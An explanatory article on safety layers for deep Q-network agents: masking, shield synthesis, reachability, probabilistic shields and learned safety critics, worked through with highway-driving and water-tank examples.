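# Safety Layers That Restrict the Actions of Deep Q-Networks

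## Q-learning agents and layers that restrict their actions

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error. It acts, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward over time. A deep Q-network (DQN) is an agent that uses a neural network to estimate how much reward each available action will eventually bring, and then usually takes the action with the highest estimate. The basic algorithm does not rule out dangerous actions. A safety layer filters or overrides the agent's chosen actions before they reach the environment.

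The running example is an agent that drives a car on a multi-lane highway. Once per second, it can keep its speed, accelerate, brake, or change lanes to the left.

### States, rewards and Q-values

The standard mathematical model of such a task is the Markov decision process (MDP). It has a set of states, a set of actions, a transition function $P(s' \mid s, a)$ that gives the probability of reaching state $s'$ after action $a$ in state $s$, a reward function $r$, and a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1. "Markov" means that the probabilities depend only on the current state and action, so the state has to contain everything relevant to what happens next, which for a car is a lot of information. In *Autonomous Highway Driving using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Nageshrao, Tseng and Filev (2019) trained a simulated driving agent at Ford whose state consisted of 27 numbers: four for each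 of the six nearest vehicles and three for the car itself.

The agent's objective is the return, the discounted sum of rewards from the present step onwards:

$$R_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

The discount factor $\gamma$ sets how much future rewards count relative to immediate ones. Nageshrao and colleagues used $\gamma = 0.9$ with one decision per second, so a collision ten seconds ahead counts for about 35 per cent as much as an immediate one ($0.9^{10} \approx 0.35$).

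A policy is a rule for choosing actions. The optimal Q-function, $Q^*(s,a)$, is the highest expected return that any policy can achieve after taking action $a$ in state $s$. It satisfies the Bellman equation:

$$Q^*(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\left[\, r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q^*(s',a') \,\right]$$

An action's value is its immediate reward plus the discounted value of the best action in the next state. An agent with the exact $Q^*$ would not need to plan. It could follow the greedy policy, which takes whichever of the four actions has the highest value.

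### How a DQN learns

A table of Q-values is impractical when the state is 27 continuous numbers or a screen image, so a DQN approximates the Q-function with a neural network. Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2013), in *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, introduced the method and applied it to seven video games. Their network takes the state as input and has one output per action, so that a single pass produces every Q-value at once. Training repeats these steps:

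1. The agent observes the state $s$. With probability $\epsilon$ it takes a random action, and otherwise the greedy one. Mnih and colleagues lowered $\epsilon$ from 1 to 0.1 over the first million frames and then kept it there.
2. The environment returns a reward $r$ and a next state $s'$. The agent stores the transition $(s, a, r, s')$ in a replay buffer, a memory of recent experience.
3. The algorithm draws a random batch of transitions from the buffer. Consecutive moments of driving are very similar, and random draws break up this correlation.
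4. For each transition it computes a bootstrap target, $y = r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s', a'; \theta^-)$, or simply $y = r$ if the episode ended there.
5. It adjusts the network's weights $\theta$ by gradient descent to reduce the squared error $(y - Q(s,a;\theta))^2$.

The weights $\theta^-$ in step 4 belong to a target network, a copy of the Q-network that the algorithm refreshes only at set intervals. *Whatever Does Not Kill Deep Reinforcement Learning, Makes It Stronger* (2017) describes the 2015 version of DQN, which added the target network to the 2013 algorithm to prevent oscillation. Without it, every update to the Q-network would also shift the target.

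Suppose the car accelerated, received a reward of 1, and reached a state in which the target network's outputs are 6 for keeping speed, 8 for accelerating, 5 for braking and 4 for changing lane. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the target is $1 + 0.9 \times 8 = 8.2$. If the network's current estimate for accelerating in the original state is 7, training moves it up towards 8.2. The 8 is also an estimate, and if it is too high, the error passes back to the earlier state. Among the variants of DQN, Double DQN changes the target rule, Dueling DQN changes the network's structure, and distributional DQN changes the network's output.

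### Where unsafe actions come from

*DRNet* (2023), a lane-changing method, gives the example of a car in the leftmost lane that is closing on a slower vehicle. In this situation, it excludes accelerating and changing lanes to the left, where there is no lane.

The agent will still select those actions when it explores. At the start of training, when $\epsilon = 1$, half of the car's decisions in this situation are dangerous. At $\epsilon = 0.1$, each decision has a 5 per cent chance of being dangerous, even if the greedy action is always safe. Over twenty such decisions, the chance of at least one dangerous action is about 64 per cent. Nageshrao and colleagues point out that a standard agent may have to collide several times before it learns not to steer into a barricaded lane.

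Setting $\epsilon$ to zero after training removes the danger from random actions, but the greedy policy can still choose a dangerous action if the network overestimates its value. Suppose braking is worth 5 and accelerating is worth −20, but few transitions in the buffer resembled this state, and the network outputs 5.0 for braking and 5.3 for accelerating. The greedy policy then accelerates. Because it chooses the action with the highest output, one overestimate among the four outputs can cause this mistake even if the other three are accurate.

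This problem can persist for a long time. Nageshrao and colleagues ran their trained agent without exploration and kept retraining it on the cases that their safety check caught. Over 30,000 episodes, the number of these cases fell but never reached zero. The reasons they suggest are approximation error in the network and the rigidity of their own rules. Rigid rules also catch some harmless actions, so not every caught action would have been dangerous.

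### What a safety layer does

A safety layer relies on a safety test, a function $\varphi(s,a)$ that equals 1 if action $a$ is allowed in state $s$ and 0 if it is not. The actions that pass make up the safe action set for that state. Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues (2022) use this formulation in *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*. They also require that a test meant to support a proof never accept an unsafe action, though it may reject a safe one.

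The proposed action is the one the agent chooses, and the executed action is the one the environment receives. The layer can remove disallowed actions before the agent chooses (masking), substitute an allowed action afterwards (replacement), or move the choice to the nearest allowed action (projection). In the example above, the test rejects accelerating, so the car brakes despite the network's mistaken value of 5.3. This approach suits a DQN because its list of actions is short enough for the layer to test every one.

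*Safe Exploration in Continuous Action Spaces* (2018) is an early source for the term "safety layer", which it uses for a component that corrects continuous actions. A shield is a safety layer whose test for actions is derived from a model of the environment and a stated specification. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017) require a shield to enforce the specification during both learning and use, and to interfere as little as possible, forbidding an action only if it could endanger safety. The second requirement excludes some trivial solutions, such as a layer that allows a car only to brake, which might prevent it from ever hitting the vehicle ahead but would make it useless.

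The test also has to look ahead. Alshiekh and colleagues give the example of a car heading for a cliff, which must slow down long before the edge. A car approaching the slower vehicle must also brake early. If it is closing at 10 metres per second and can brake at 4 metres per second squared, it needs 12.5 metres to match the other vehicle's speed. At a gap of 12 metres, the car has not yet collided, but it can no longer brake in time and has no free lane to move into. A test that checks only for a collision within the next second would let the car reach this point.

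### Penalties and cost constraints

The simplest alternative to a layer is to leave the agent free and subtract a penalty from its reward whenever it collides. The difficulty is choosing the size of the penalty. OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019), a set of test environments for safe learning, came with the example of a self-driving car that earns money per trip and pays a fine per collision. If the pay is high enough, reckless driving is the better policy. Suppose reckless driving earns 2 extra units per trip and causes a collision on one trip in a hundred. A fine of 100 costs an average of 1 unit per trip, so reckless driving still earns more. Only a fine above 200 makes careful driving optimal.

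*Safe Value Functions* (Massiani, Heim and colleagues, 2021) proves that in deterministic systems, any sufficiently large finite penalty makes the optimal controller safe wherever safety is possible. However, designers often cannot compute how large the penalty must be, and the theorem concerns the exact optimum, which a DQN only approximates. Very large penalties can also discourage exploration and make the numerical problem badly conditioned. Mnih and colleagues set all positive rewards to 1 and all negative rewards to −1 during training, so that one learning rate would suit every game. A driving agent trained with this step will treat a collision penalty of 1,000 exactly like a penalty of 1.

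The other alternative keeps safety out of the reward and gives it a budget. The designer defines a cost $c(s,a)$, for instance 1 for a collision and 0 otherwise, and asks for the policy with the highest return among those whose expected cost stays within a limit $\xi$. Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, write this as

$$\max_\pi V_r^\pi \quad \text{subject to} \quad V_c^\pi \le \xi$$

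where $V_r^\pi$ and $V_c^\pi$ are the expected discounted sums of reward and cost over a run under policy $\pi$. A common way to solve it, the Lagrangian method, puts the cost back into the objective as a fine and adjusts the fine during training until the agent meets the limit. OpenAI favoured this approach because the designer picks an acceptable collision rate, which is easier to justify than a price per collision.

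The constraint applies to an average, though. With a limit of 0.01 collisions per run, a policy that crashes once in a hundred runs complies. *Enforcing Hard Constraints with Soft Barriers* (2022) makes the same objection more generally. Such constraints limit expected cumulative behaviour over a whole trajectory, while many safety requirements apply to each point along it.

Penalties and cost constraints have the advantage of not needing a model of the environment. However, the agent learns about danger by experiencing it, and every action remains available at every step. A safety layer can block the first dangerous action of the first episode, provided that someone has supplied a test that recognises it. *Safe Reinforcement Learning of Autonomous Highway Driving* (2026) applies these approaches to the same task, with baselines that include a DQN with collision penalties, a DQN whose actions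 must pass a safety check, and a Lagrangian DQN.

### Soft, probabilistic and hard guarantees

*Safe Learning in Robotics* (Brunke, Greeff and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes three levels of safety. Let $c$ now be a quantity that is positive when the system breaks a constraint, such as the required gap minus the actual gap. A hard guarantee means $c \le 0$ at every step. A probabilistic guarantee means $c \le 0$ holds at each step with at least a stated probability $p$. Soft safety means only that the method encourages the agent to respect the constraint. The paper places reward penalties and limits on expected total cost at this level.

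A safety probability stated per step can mislead a reader who is thinking about whole runs. With $p = 0.99$ and independent steps, a run of 200 steps has only a 13 per cent chance of containing no violation, so it matters whether a stated probability refers to a step or a run. Wachi and colleagues treat the per-run version as a separate problem and note that the probability of entering an unsafe state at least once is no greater than the expected number of unsafe states in the run. A policy that keeps this expected number below 0.01 therefore has at least a 99 per cent chance of completing a run without a violation. This means that soft and probabilistic safety are not sharply distinct, but the 99 per cent figure holds only if training has produced a policy within the limit.

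A safety layer may offer any of these levels. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, an overview in *Communications of the ACM*, explains that a shield built on a worst-case model can give an absolute guarantee, while one built on a probabilistic model keeps the risk of an action below a threshold. Both depend on the model, so neither gives protection in a state that the model wrongly marks as harmless. The highway check that Nageshrao and colleagues used is also a safety layer, but it relies on common-sense rules about gaps and lanes and comes with no proof.

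*A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions* (2025) says that hard guarantees are appropriate where a single violation is catastrophic, but that they require accurate models and a tolerance for cautious behaviour. It recommends combining a hard filter on executed actions with soft penalties during training. This is sensible engineering advice, but a designer who follows it changes both the actions the agent can execute and the penalties it receives in training.

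### The attribution problem

Suppose that a plain DQN crashes the car in 10 per cent of runs, and a Dueling network behind a new safety layer crashes it in 1 per cent. These two figures don't show whether the layer accounts for the whole improvement, the new network contributed, or the new network is even worse than the old one and the layer made up for it. The Ford agent partly has this problem, because Nageshrao and colleagues introduced Double DQN, a safety check and a separate buffer for unsafe actions together. They also trained the same agent without the check, and it always ended in collision, which is strong evidence for the check. But they did not put a plain DQN behind the check, so the contribution of Double DQN to safety remains unknown. *Analyzing Collision Rates in Large-Scale Mixed Traffic Control via Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) attributes better sensitivity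 to rare events such as collisions to the network, in this case Rainbow, a DQN that combines several variants. *SARAD* (2026) adds a collision predictor and other components to a driving agent in stages, which is more informative, but each of its learning curves shows a single training run, and two runs of an identical agent can differ by chance. *Proactive Context-Forecasted Safety Constraints for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (2026) provides a cleaner comparison, in which the same learners crashed in 11.76 per cent of cases on a highway layout with the layer off and 0.34 per cent with it on. These figures are averages over DQN and PPO, an algorithm that learns a policy directly, so they don't show whether the layer helped one learner more than the other.

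## Safety tests built from rules and models

Designers can write a safety test as a short rule that predicts whether an action will lead to failure. They can also model the environment and use a program to compute the situations in which failure can no longer be avoided.

### Hand-written driving rules

Baheri, Nageshrao and colleagues (2019), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Enhanced Safety for Autonomous Highway Driving*, put a rule from common driving practice behind a Double DQN on a simulated three-lane highway. For each nearby vehicle, the rule requires

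$$d - T_{\min}\, v > d_{\min}$$

where $d$ is the gap, $v$ the closing speed, $T_{\min}$ a minimum time to collision and $d_{\min}$ a minimum gap. The left side is the gap that will remain after $T_{\min}$ seconds if neither vehicle changes speed. When an action fails, the layer picks a substitute according to the time to collision: hard braking if it is very short, ordinary braking if it is somewhat longer, and otherwise keeping speed.

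Suppose $T_{\min}$ is 2 seconds and $d_{\min}$ is 5 metres. For a car closing at 10 metres per second, the rule requires a gap of more than 25 metres. If the car brakes at 4 metres per second squared, it needs only 12.5 metres to stop. At 20 metres per second, the rule requires more than 45 metres, but the braking distance is 50 metres. The required gap grows linearly with closing speed, while braking distance grows with its square, so the same settings are overcautious in slow approaches and unsafe in fast ones.

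The assumption of constant speed causes a second problem. If two cars drive at 30 metres per second with 10 metres between them, the closing speed is zero and the rule accepts the gap. If the front car then brakes at 4 metres per second squared and the agent's car brakes equally hard one second later, the gap shrinks by 2 metres in the first second and by 4 metres in each second after that, so the cars collide after three seconds. Ordinary braking can no longer prevent the collision by the time the rule rejects the gap.

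The traffic in this simulation changed lanes at random, and in 3,000 test runs the agent with only the hand-written rule still collided, more often in denser traffic. Baheri and colleagues add that such rules can restrict a car too much. To address these problems, they used a neural network that predicts the other vehicles' movements, a step towards learned tests. However, a hand-written rule takes little computation and is easy to inspect.

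### From a specification to a shield

Shield synthesis, as Alshiekh and colleagues describe it, derives the allowed actions in five steps:

1. **Specification.** The designer writes the requirement in linear temporal logic, a language for statements about sequences of events. The operator $G$ means "always" and $X$ means "at the next step", so $G(\text{level} < 100)$ says that a water level stays below 100 at every step. The requirement has to be one whose violation always shows after finitely many steps. "The tank never overflows" qualifies. "The tank eventually fills" does not, because no finite wait proves that it never will. A program turns the formula into an automaton, which reads events one at a time and enters an error state when they break the requirement.
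2. **Coarse model.** A second automaton describes how the environment can respond to each action. It needs no probabilities and can leave out everything irrelevant to safety, but it must include every response that the real environment can produce. For a simulated car, the shield's only input was which side of the car was within 60 pixels of a wall.
3. **Safety game.** The program combines the two automata into a game. In each turn the environment chooses an observation and the agent chooses an action. The agent loses if the specification's automaton enters its error state. If the environment does something that the model excludes, the agent wins by definition, because the shield only has to work where the model holds.
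4. **Winning region.** This is the set of game states from which the agent can avoid losing forever, whatever the environment does. The algorithm starts with all states that do not themselves break the specification. It deletes every state in which each action could lead outside the remaining set, and repeats this until nothing changes.
5. **Allowed actions.** In a winning state, the shield allows an action only if every possible next state is also winning.

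### The water tank

The worked example in the same paper is a 100-litre hot-water tank. The agent opens and closes the inlet valve and tries to save heating energy. Water flows out at 0 to 1 litre per second, and flows in at 1 to 2 litres per second when the valve is open. The tank must not overflow or run dry, and the valve must stay in each new position for at least three seconds to limit wear.

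Suppose the tank holds 94 litres and the agent tries to open the valve, which must then stay open for three seconds. In the worst case, 2 litres per second flow in and nothing flows out, so the level rises to 96, 98 and then 100, which breaks the specification. The algorithm finds this by working backwards. A level of 98 with one compulsory second of inflow left is a losing state, even though the tank has not yet overflowed, and so is 96 with two seconds left. The shield forbids opening the valve at 94 because doing so can lead to these states. Opening at 93 leads to 99 at worst, and then the valve can close, so 93 is the highest level at which the shield allows the valve to open.

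The lower limit follows in the same way. Once the valve closes, it stays closed for three seconds, during which up to 3 litres can drain away. Closing it at 3 litres could therefore empty the tank, so the shield keeps it open until the level reaches 4, which leaves at least 1 litre after the three seconds. Keeping the valve open until then is safe because at least as much water flows in as flows out.

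The complete game has 602 states, and synthesising the shield took less than a second. Whether an action is allowed depends on both the level and the time since the valve last moved, so the state $s$ in the safety test $\varphi(s,a)$ has to include a timer.

Alshiekh and colleagues prove two properties of shields built this way. The first is correctness. A run starts in the winning region, every state in that region has at least one action that keeps the run inside it, and the shield allows only such actions. The agent therefore always has an allowed action, and the specification can fail only after the environment departs from the model.

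The second is minimal interference, which means that a shield based only on the model cannot safely allow more actions. For every action the shield blocks, there is some environment, consistent with the model and everything observed so far, where allowing that action would create a real chance of a violation whatever the agent did afterwards.

Both properties are guaranteed only for the model. If the real inflow never exceeds 1.5 litres per second, opening the valve at 94 would bring the level to 98.5 at most, but the shield still forbids it. If the real inflow can reach 2.5 litres per second, opening the valve at 93 can bring the level to 100.5, and the proof no longer applies to the tank.

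### Invariant sets and reachability

Gaps and speeds are continuous, so a car has no finite list of game states. The counterpart of the winning region is a control-invariant set, a set of safe states in which the agent always has an action that keeps it inside the set despite any disturbance within stated bounds. For a car behind a slower vehicle that holds its speed, one such set contains the states where the gap exceeds the braking distance, which is $v^2/8$ for braking at 4 metres per second squared. The safety test then only needs to check whether the next state is certain to be in the set.

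With a gap of 25 metres, a closing speed of 10 metres per second and no free lane, the test rejects accelerating at 2 metres per second squared for one second. That would leave a gap of 14 metres at a closing speed of 12 metres per second, which requires 18 metres of braking. Keeping speed passes because it leaves 15 metres and requires 12.5. One second later, keeping speed again would leave only 5 metres, so it fails. Braking would leave 7 metres at a closing speed of 6 metres per second, which requires 4.5 metres, so it is now the only allowed action.

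Reachability analysis can run the check without a precomputed set for every state. It calculates all the states the car could reach by taking the action and then following a fallback plan, such as one second of acceleration followed by full braking. The calculation overestimates the range of these states so that it covers every possible outcome. The action passes if none of these states is unsafe and the plan ends in a region where the car can remain safe indefinitely, such as following another car at the same speed with an adequate gap. If no new plan passes at a later step, the car can continue with the last one that did.

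Krasowski and colleagues show by induction that such tests never leave the agent without an allowed action, provided the starting state has one. The test accepts an action only if every state it could lead to is safe and has at least one allowed action. After the agent executes an allowed action, the new state is therefore safe and has an allowed action too, and the same holds at every later step until the episode ends. The proof does not cover a run that begins 12 metres behind the slower vehicle, closing at 10 metres per second, because no action is allowed at the first step.

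A proof of safety for a driving agent also needs bounds on what other road users do, and the agent cannot rule out being hit from behind, whatever it does. Krasowski and colleagues note that designers often weaken the specification to "legal safety", which does not count unavoidable collisions caused by others as violations. An agent proven safe in this sense may therefore still be involved in crashes.

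### Probabilistic shields

A worst-case test forbids every action that could lead to harm with any probability, however small. Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026), in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs*, point out that this may block most actions. Probabilistic shields tolerate some risk instead, and usually define the risk of an action as

$$\text{risk}(s,a) = \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, V_{\min}(s')$$

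where $V_{\min}(s')$ is the lowest probability of a violation that any policy can achieve from $s'$. The formula therefore assumes that the agent will behave as safely as possible after this one action.

The shield compares each action's risk with a threshold. If the threshold is fixed at 0.1, no action is allowed in a state where the safest action has a risk of 0.2. *Online Shielding for Stochastic Systems* (Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues, 2020) avoids this with a relative limit, which allows an action if $\delta$ times its risk is no greater than the risk of the safest action. With $\delta = 0.5$, actions with risks up to 0.4 are allowed in that state. With $\delta = 1$, only the safest actions are allowed. But if some action carries no risk, a relative limit with any positive $\delta$ allows only riskless actions, which makes it as strict as a worst-case shield.

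Neither kind of limit bounds the risk of a whole run. An example from Heck and colleagues, adapted here to driving, has three stretches of road. On each of the first two, the agent can either overtake, with a crash probability of 0.1, or wait, with no risk of a crash. On the third, the crash probability is 0.1 whatever the agent does. Suppose the limit is 0.2.

The risk of overtaking on the first stretch is calculated as $0.1 + 0.9 \times 0.1 = 0.19$, on the assumption that the agent will wait on the second, so the shield allows it. The calculation is the same on the second stretch, and the shield allows overtaking there too. An agent that overtakes both times crashes with probability $1 - 0.9^3 = 0.271$, although neither decision exceeded the limit. With ten chances to overtake before the last stretch, the calculated risk of each would still be 0.19, but an agent that took them all would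 crash in 69 per cent of runs.

### Bounding the risk of a whole run

One fix is to track the risk already taken. In the example, waiting throughout gives a crash probability of 0.1, so a whole-run limit of 0.2 leaves a budget of 0.1 for added risk. The first overtaking adds 0.09, which is within the budget. The second would add 0.09 weighted by the 0.9 probability of getting that far, bringing the total added risk to 0.171. This exceeds the budget, so the shield blocks the second overtaking and the run's risk stays at 0.19.

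This bookkeeping works because the example has only one road. With branches, Heck and colleagues prove that for every limit strictly between 0 and 1, there are environments in which no shield can keep every agent within the limit without interfering with some agent that already meets it. Their proof uses a limit of 0.5 and a random event that sends the agent to one of two places with equal probability. Each place offers a safe action and a fatal one. An agent that would choose the fatal action in only one place meets the limit, while one that would choose it in both always fails. If an agent chooses the fatal action in the first place, the shield has no information about what it would have done in the second. Blocking the choice interferes with an agent that would have been safe in the second place. If the shield allows the choice, it must always block the fatal action in the second place,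 which interferes with an agent that would choose the fatal action only there. The conflict disappears when the limit is zero, which is why the worst-case shield can have both properties.

The paper offers several compromises. An "optimistic" shield assumes that the agent behaves as safely as possible on the branches it did not visit. It never blocks a safe agent, but in the two-place example it allows both fatal actions. A "pessimistic" shield assumes that the agent behaves as unsafely as possible on those branches. It guarantees that the agent stays within the limit, but in the experiments it permitted the same actions as a worst-case shield.

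The most useful compromise is a "saturated" shield, which keeps the whole-run guarantee but could not permit any further agent without breaking it. In the example, such a shield might allow the fatal action in the first of the two places and forbid it in the second. Heck and colleagues work toward a saturated shield step by step, starting with one that allows only the safest actions. They then go through the choices an agent has made, each together with the history that led to it. They add a choice if the riskiest agent that the enlarged shield would permit stays within the limit, and discard it otherwise. The order matters, since an unimportant choice added early can use up the allowance for a better one. The shield can also grow while the agent is running, but only between episodes, because updating it after every step destroys the guarantee.

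In a simulated drone-delivery task where the probability of failure was limited to 0.2, a reward-seeking agent without a shield failed with probability 0.24. A worst-case shield reduced this to zero but allowed only 21 per cent of the agent's actions. A shield with a per-decision threshold allowed nearly all actions and left the risk at 0.24, above the limit. A shield built from recorded choices allowed 66 per cent and kept the risk at 0.2. The gain was smaller with stricter limits, and at 0.01 this shield allowed 22 per cent. These shields need the complete probabilistic model, and most of them also need the history of the run. The allowed actions in a given state can differ depending on the risks already taken, much as the water tank's allowed actions depend on a timer.

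### Computing cost and problem size

The number of state variables largely determines what a designer can compute. A grid over two variables, gap and closing speed, has 10,000 cells if each variable is divided into 100. A grid over the 20 numbers that describe the state in the highway simulation of Baheri and colleagues would have $10^{40}$. A practical test therefore uses only the few variables that matter for safety and leaves the rest to the Q-network.

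For continuous systems, Krasowski and colleagues compare two forms of reachability analysis. Hamilton-Jacobi-Isaacs analysis treats the problem as a game against disturbances and can handle unsafe regions of any shape, but its computation time grows exponentially with the number of variables and becomes impractical beyond about four. Set-based analysis encloses the possible states in simple geometric shapes. Its computation time usually grows only polynomially, but the shapes it can use are restricted.

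Another approach is to divide the continuous space into small regions and solve a safety game on them. *Shielded Reinforcement Learning for Hybrid Systems* (Brorholt, Jensen and colleagues, 2023) does this for a task in which the agent keeps a ball bouncing by hitting it. With 3.6 million regions, rigorously calculating where each action could lead took 41 hours, while simulating each action from evenly spaced points in every region took 19 minutes. But simulation can miss outcomes, and on a coarser grid, a shield built with too few points per region allowed an unsafe run. With more points, a million episodes of random actions produced no violation, which is strong statistical evidence but not a proof. The same method produced a shield for a car-following task with 1.5 million regions in 13 to 36 minutes.

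A shield can also postpone the calculation until the agent needs it. Könighofer and colleagues tested this on a two-player version of the computer game Snake, in which the program assesses the next corridor while the snake moves through the current one. Looking up to 17 steps ahead took less than one second in every measured case. Precomputing a shield for a similar game with a ten-step horizon had taken about six hours. The computation time during play grows exponentially with the horizon, and near 30 steps it averaged more than ten seconds. A short horizon also limits safety, because the calculated risk leaves out any trap that closes after the last step considered.

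| Method | Model needed | Computing cost | Problem size | Protection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gap and time-to-collision rules | Current gaps and speeds | One formula per vehicle | Many vehicles | No proof |
| Worst-case shield | Finite model of all possible responses | Under a second for the water tank | Small discrete models | Hard guarantee within the model |
| Hamilton-Jacobi-Isaacs reachability | Equations of motion, bounded disturbances | Exponential in the number of variables | About four variables | Hard guarantee within the model |
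| Set-based reachability | Equations of motion, bounded disturbances | Usually polynomial | More variables, restricted shapes | Hard guarantee within the model |
| Sampled grid | Simulator | Minutes to hours | Millions of regions, few variables | Statistical evidence |
| Online probabilistic shield | Probabilities of others' behaviour | Under a second for 17 steps | Large maps, short horizons | Risk limit per decision |
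| Constructed whole-run shield | Complete probabilistic model | At least 700 checks per second | Tested up to 87,000 states | Risk limit per run |

A sensible starting point for the highway agent is an invariant set over gap and closing speed, applied to each neighbouring vehicle. This set has two variables and corrects the linear rule's error at high closing speeds. It should account for the possibility that the vehicle ahead may brake hard, which the simple set $v^2/8$ does not.

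### Current tools

Shield synthesis used to require much specialist programming. In *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, Pranger and Könighofer (2026) present TempestPy, a Python library that connects their shield generator, Tempest, to Gymnasium, a standard interface for reinforcement-learning environments. The user writes a model in PRISM, a language for probabilistic systems, and supplies a safety property and a threshold. In one example, the property is the lowest probability of reaching an unsafe state within 15 steps, and the threshold is 0.05. The user also writes a function that translates the agent's observations into states of the model. TempestPy computes the risk of every action in every state once, before training. If no action meets the threshold, masking allows the least risky ones.

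Writing the model remains the hard part. For experiments, Pranger and Könighofer provide MiniGridSafe, a collection of small grid worlds with slippery floors and moving opponents. It automatically generates the PRISM model from the environment, so the two match by construction and no translation function is needed. In experiments that used PPO rather than a DQN, an agent had to reach a goal in one of these worlds without slipping into lava. Shields with thresholds of 0.01 and 0.001 kept violations low from the start of training, while agents without a shield continued to fall in even after they had learned to collect a reasonable reward. The shielded agents still had a few violations, which is expected when the threshold is above zero and applies to each decision separately.

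TempestPy stores every state of the model explicitly, so it can handle only small state spaces. For continuous systems, Brorholt and colleagues combined their own shield generator with UPPAAL Stratego, which trains a controller within the allowed actions and then estimates its safety from simulated runs. The whole-run shields of Heck and colleagues are available as a research prototype built on Storm, which analyses probabilistic models and also underlies Tempest.

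## Safety tests learned from data

Hand-written rules and shields require knowledge of how the environment behaves, which is unavailable for some systems. For example, a silicone robot limb that bends when an electric current heats metal coils inside it has no usable equations of motion, and nobody can give reliable probabilities for what other drivers will do. In such cases, the designer can estimate the safety test from recorded experience.

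### Safety critics

A safety critic is a second Q-function that estimates future failure instead of future reward. Srinivasan, Eysenbach and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to be Safe*, trained one from a single signal, $I(s)$, which equals 1 if state $s$ is a failure, such as a collision, and 0 otherwise. Recognising a collision is much easier than describing every situation that leads to one. The critic's output, $Q_{\text{safe}}(s,a)$, is the estimated discounted probability that the agent will fail after taking action $a$ in state $s$. Its bootstrap target is

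$$y = I(s) + (1 - I(s))\,\gamma_{\text{safe}}\, Q_{\text{safe}}(s', a'; \psi^-)$$

where $a'$ is the action that the agent's policy takes in the next state and $\psi^-$ are the weights of a target network. Training reduces the squared error, as in a DQN, but the target contains no maximum over actions, which would give the risk of the most dangerous behaviour possible. Suppose the car keeps its speed, does not collide, and then brakes in a state where the target network puts the risk of braking at 0.1. With $\gamma_{\text{safe}} = 0.9$, the target for keeping speed is 0.09. If the current estimate is 0.15, training lowers it.

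The layer allows an action if its estimated risk is within a limit. Suppose the car is closing on a slower vehicle in the leftmost lane, and the two networks give these values:

| Action | Reward Q-value | Estimated risk | Limit of 0.05 | Limit of 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerate | 5.3 | 0.45 | Blocked | Blocked |
| Keep speed | 5.1 | 0.12 | Blocked | Allowed |
| Brake | 5.0 | 0.02 | Allowed | Allowed |
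| Change lane left | 4.0 | 0.90 | Blocked | Blocked |

The DQN accelerates without a layer, but with masking it keeps its speed at the looser limit and brakes at the stricter one. Srinivasan and colleagues saw the same effect in a simulation where the shortest route to a goal was a narrow bridge between two lava pits. The agent walked around the pits with a limit of 0.05 and crossed the bridge with a limit of 0.2. If no action passes, their layer takes the one with the lowest estimated risk.

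The estimate depends on the policy that supplies $a'$. If the data come from early random driving, even braking can look dangerous, because the agent often did something reckless afterwards. Srinivasan and colleagues therefore trained the critic on runs in which it was already filtering the actions. *FAITH* (2026) uses a separate backup policy to pick low-harm actions for the target, so the estimate is closer to how safely the agent could behave.

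Srinivasan and colleagues prove that masking keeps the discounted probability of failure within the limit, under four assumptions. The critic must be exact for every state and action the agent has experienced, and its training data must cover everything the agent meets later. Every safe state must have an action that can lead to another safe state. Any action that can lead directly into failure must do so with a probability above the limit. A neural network will not meet the first assumption exactly, so the evidence for the method comes from experiments. A simulated four-legged robot fell about 5 per cent of the time while learning to run faster, and about three times as often without the critic. When a robot hand had to turn a cube, the critic reduced drops but also lowered performance.

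Even an exact critic's output would not be a plain probability, because discounting shrinks the value of distant failures. With $\gamma_{\text{safe}} = 0.9$, a certain collision 16 steps ahead has a value of 0.185, so a test with a limit of 0.2 would allow the action. *FAITH* likewise describes its own critic's output as a practical estimate rather than a formal certificate, because of discounting and approximation error.

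### A Q-learning filter with a threshold of zero

Sue, Choudhary and colleagues (2024), in *Q-learning-based Model-free Safety Filter*, designed a reward that counteracts this discounting. They distinguish unsafe states from irrecoverable ones, which are not yet failures but lead to one whatever the agent does, as when a car can no longer brake in time and has no free lane. All other states are safe. A separate safety agent receives this reward at time $t$:

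$$r_{\text{safe}} = \begin{cases} l(s) & \text{while it stays out of the unsafe region} \\ -\dfrac{1}{\gamma^t(1-\gamma)} & \text{when it enters the unsafe region} \\ -1 & \text{if it is already inside} \end{cases}$$

The function $l(s)$ lies between 0 and 1 and grows with distance from the unsafe region. From a safe state, the agent can collect positive rewards until the episode ends, so the optimal value is positive. From an irrecoverable state, the rewards before the crash add up to less than $1/(1-\gamma)$ and the discounted penalty is at least $1/(1-\gamma)$, so the optimal value is negative. The sign of the optimal value therefore distinguishes safe states from irrecoverable ones.

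Without the factor $\gamma^t$, a state that inevitably leads to a crash could look safe. Suppose $\gamma = 0.9$ and an episode begins in a state from which the agent will inevitably crash after ten steps. The agent can collect at most 6.5 in discounted rewards before the crash. A fixed penalty of 10 would be discounted to 3.5, so the total could reach +3.0 and the state would look safe. With the factor, the penalty is 28.7, which discounts to 10 and gives a total of at most −3.5. *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a fixed penalty of $1/(1-\gamma)$, but treats the resulting values as a lower bound on the expected time to failure.

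The filter executes the proposed action if its safety value is above the threshold. Otherwise, it executes the action with the highest safety value. Because higher values mean safer actions, raising the threshold blocks more actions, unlike raising a limit on risk. With the exact optimal Q-function, an agent that starts in a safe state always remains in one. Sue and colleagues offer no guarantee for a learned Q-function, and recommend starting the threshold at zero and raising it until the filter works.

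A designer who uses this reward with a DQN should watch the size of the penalty, which reaches about 376,000 after 100 steps at $\gamma = 0.9$. This growth is why the method needs a maximum episode length. Clipping rewards to the range from −1 to 1, as the original Atari agent did, would remove the separation at zero.

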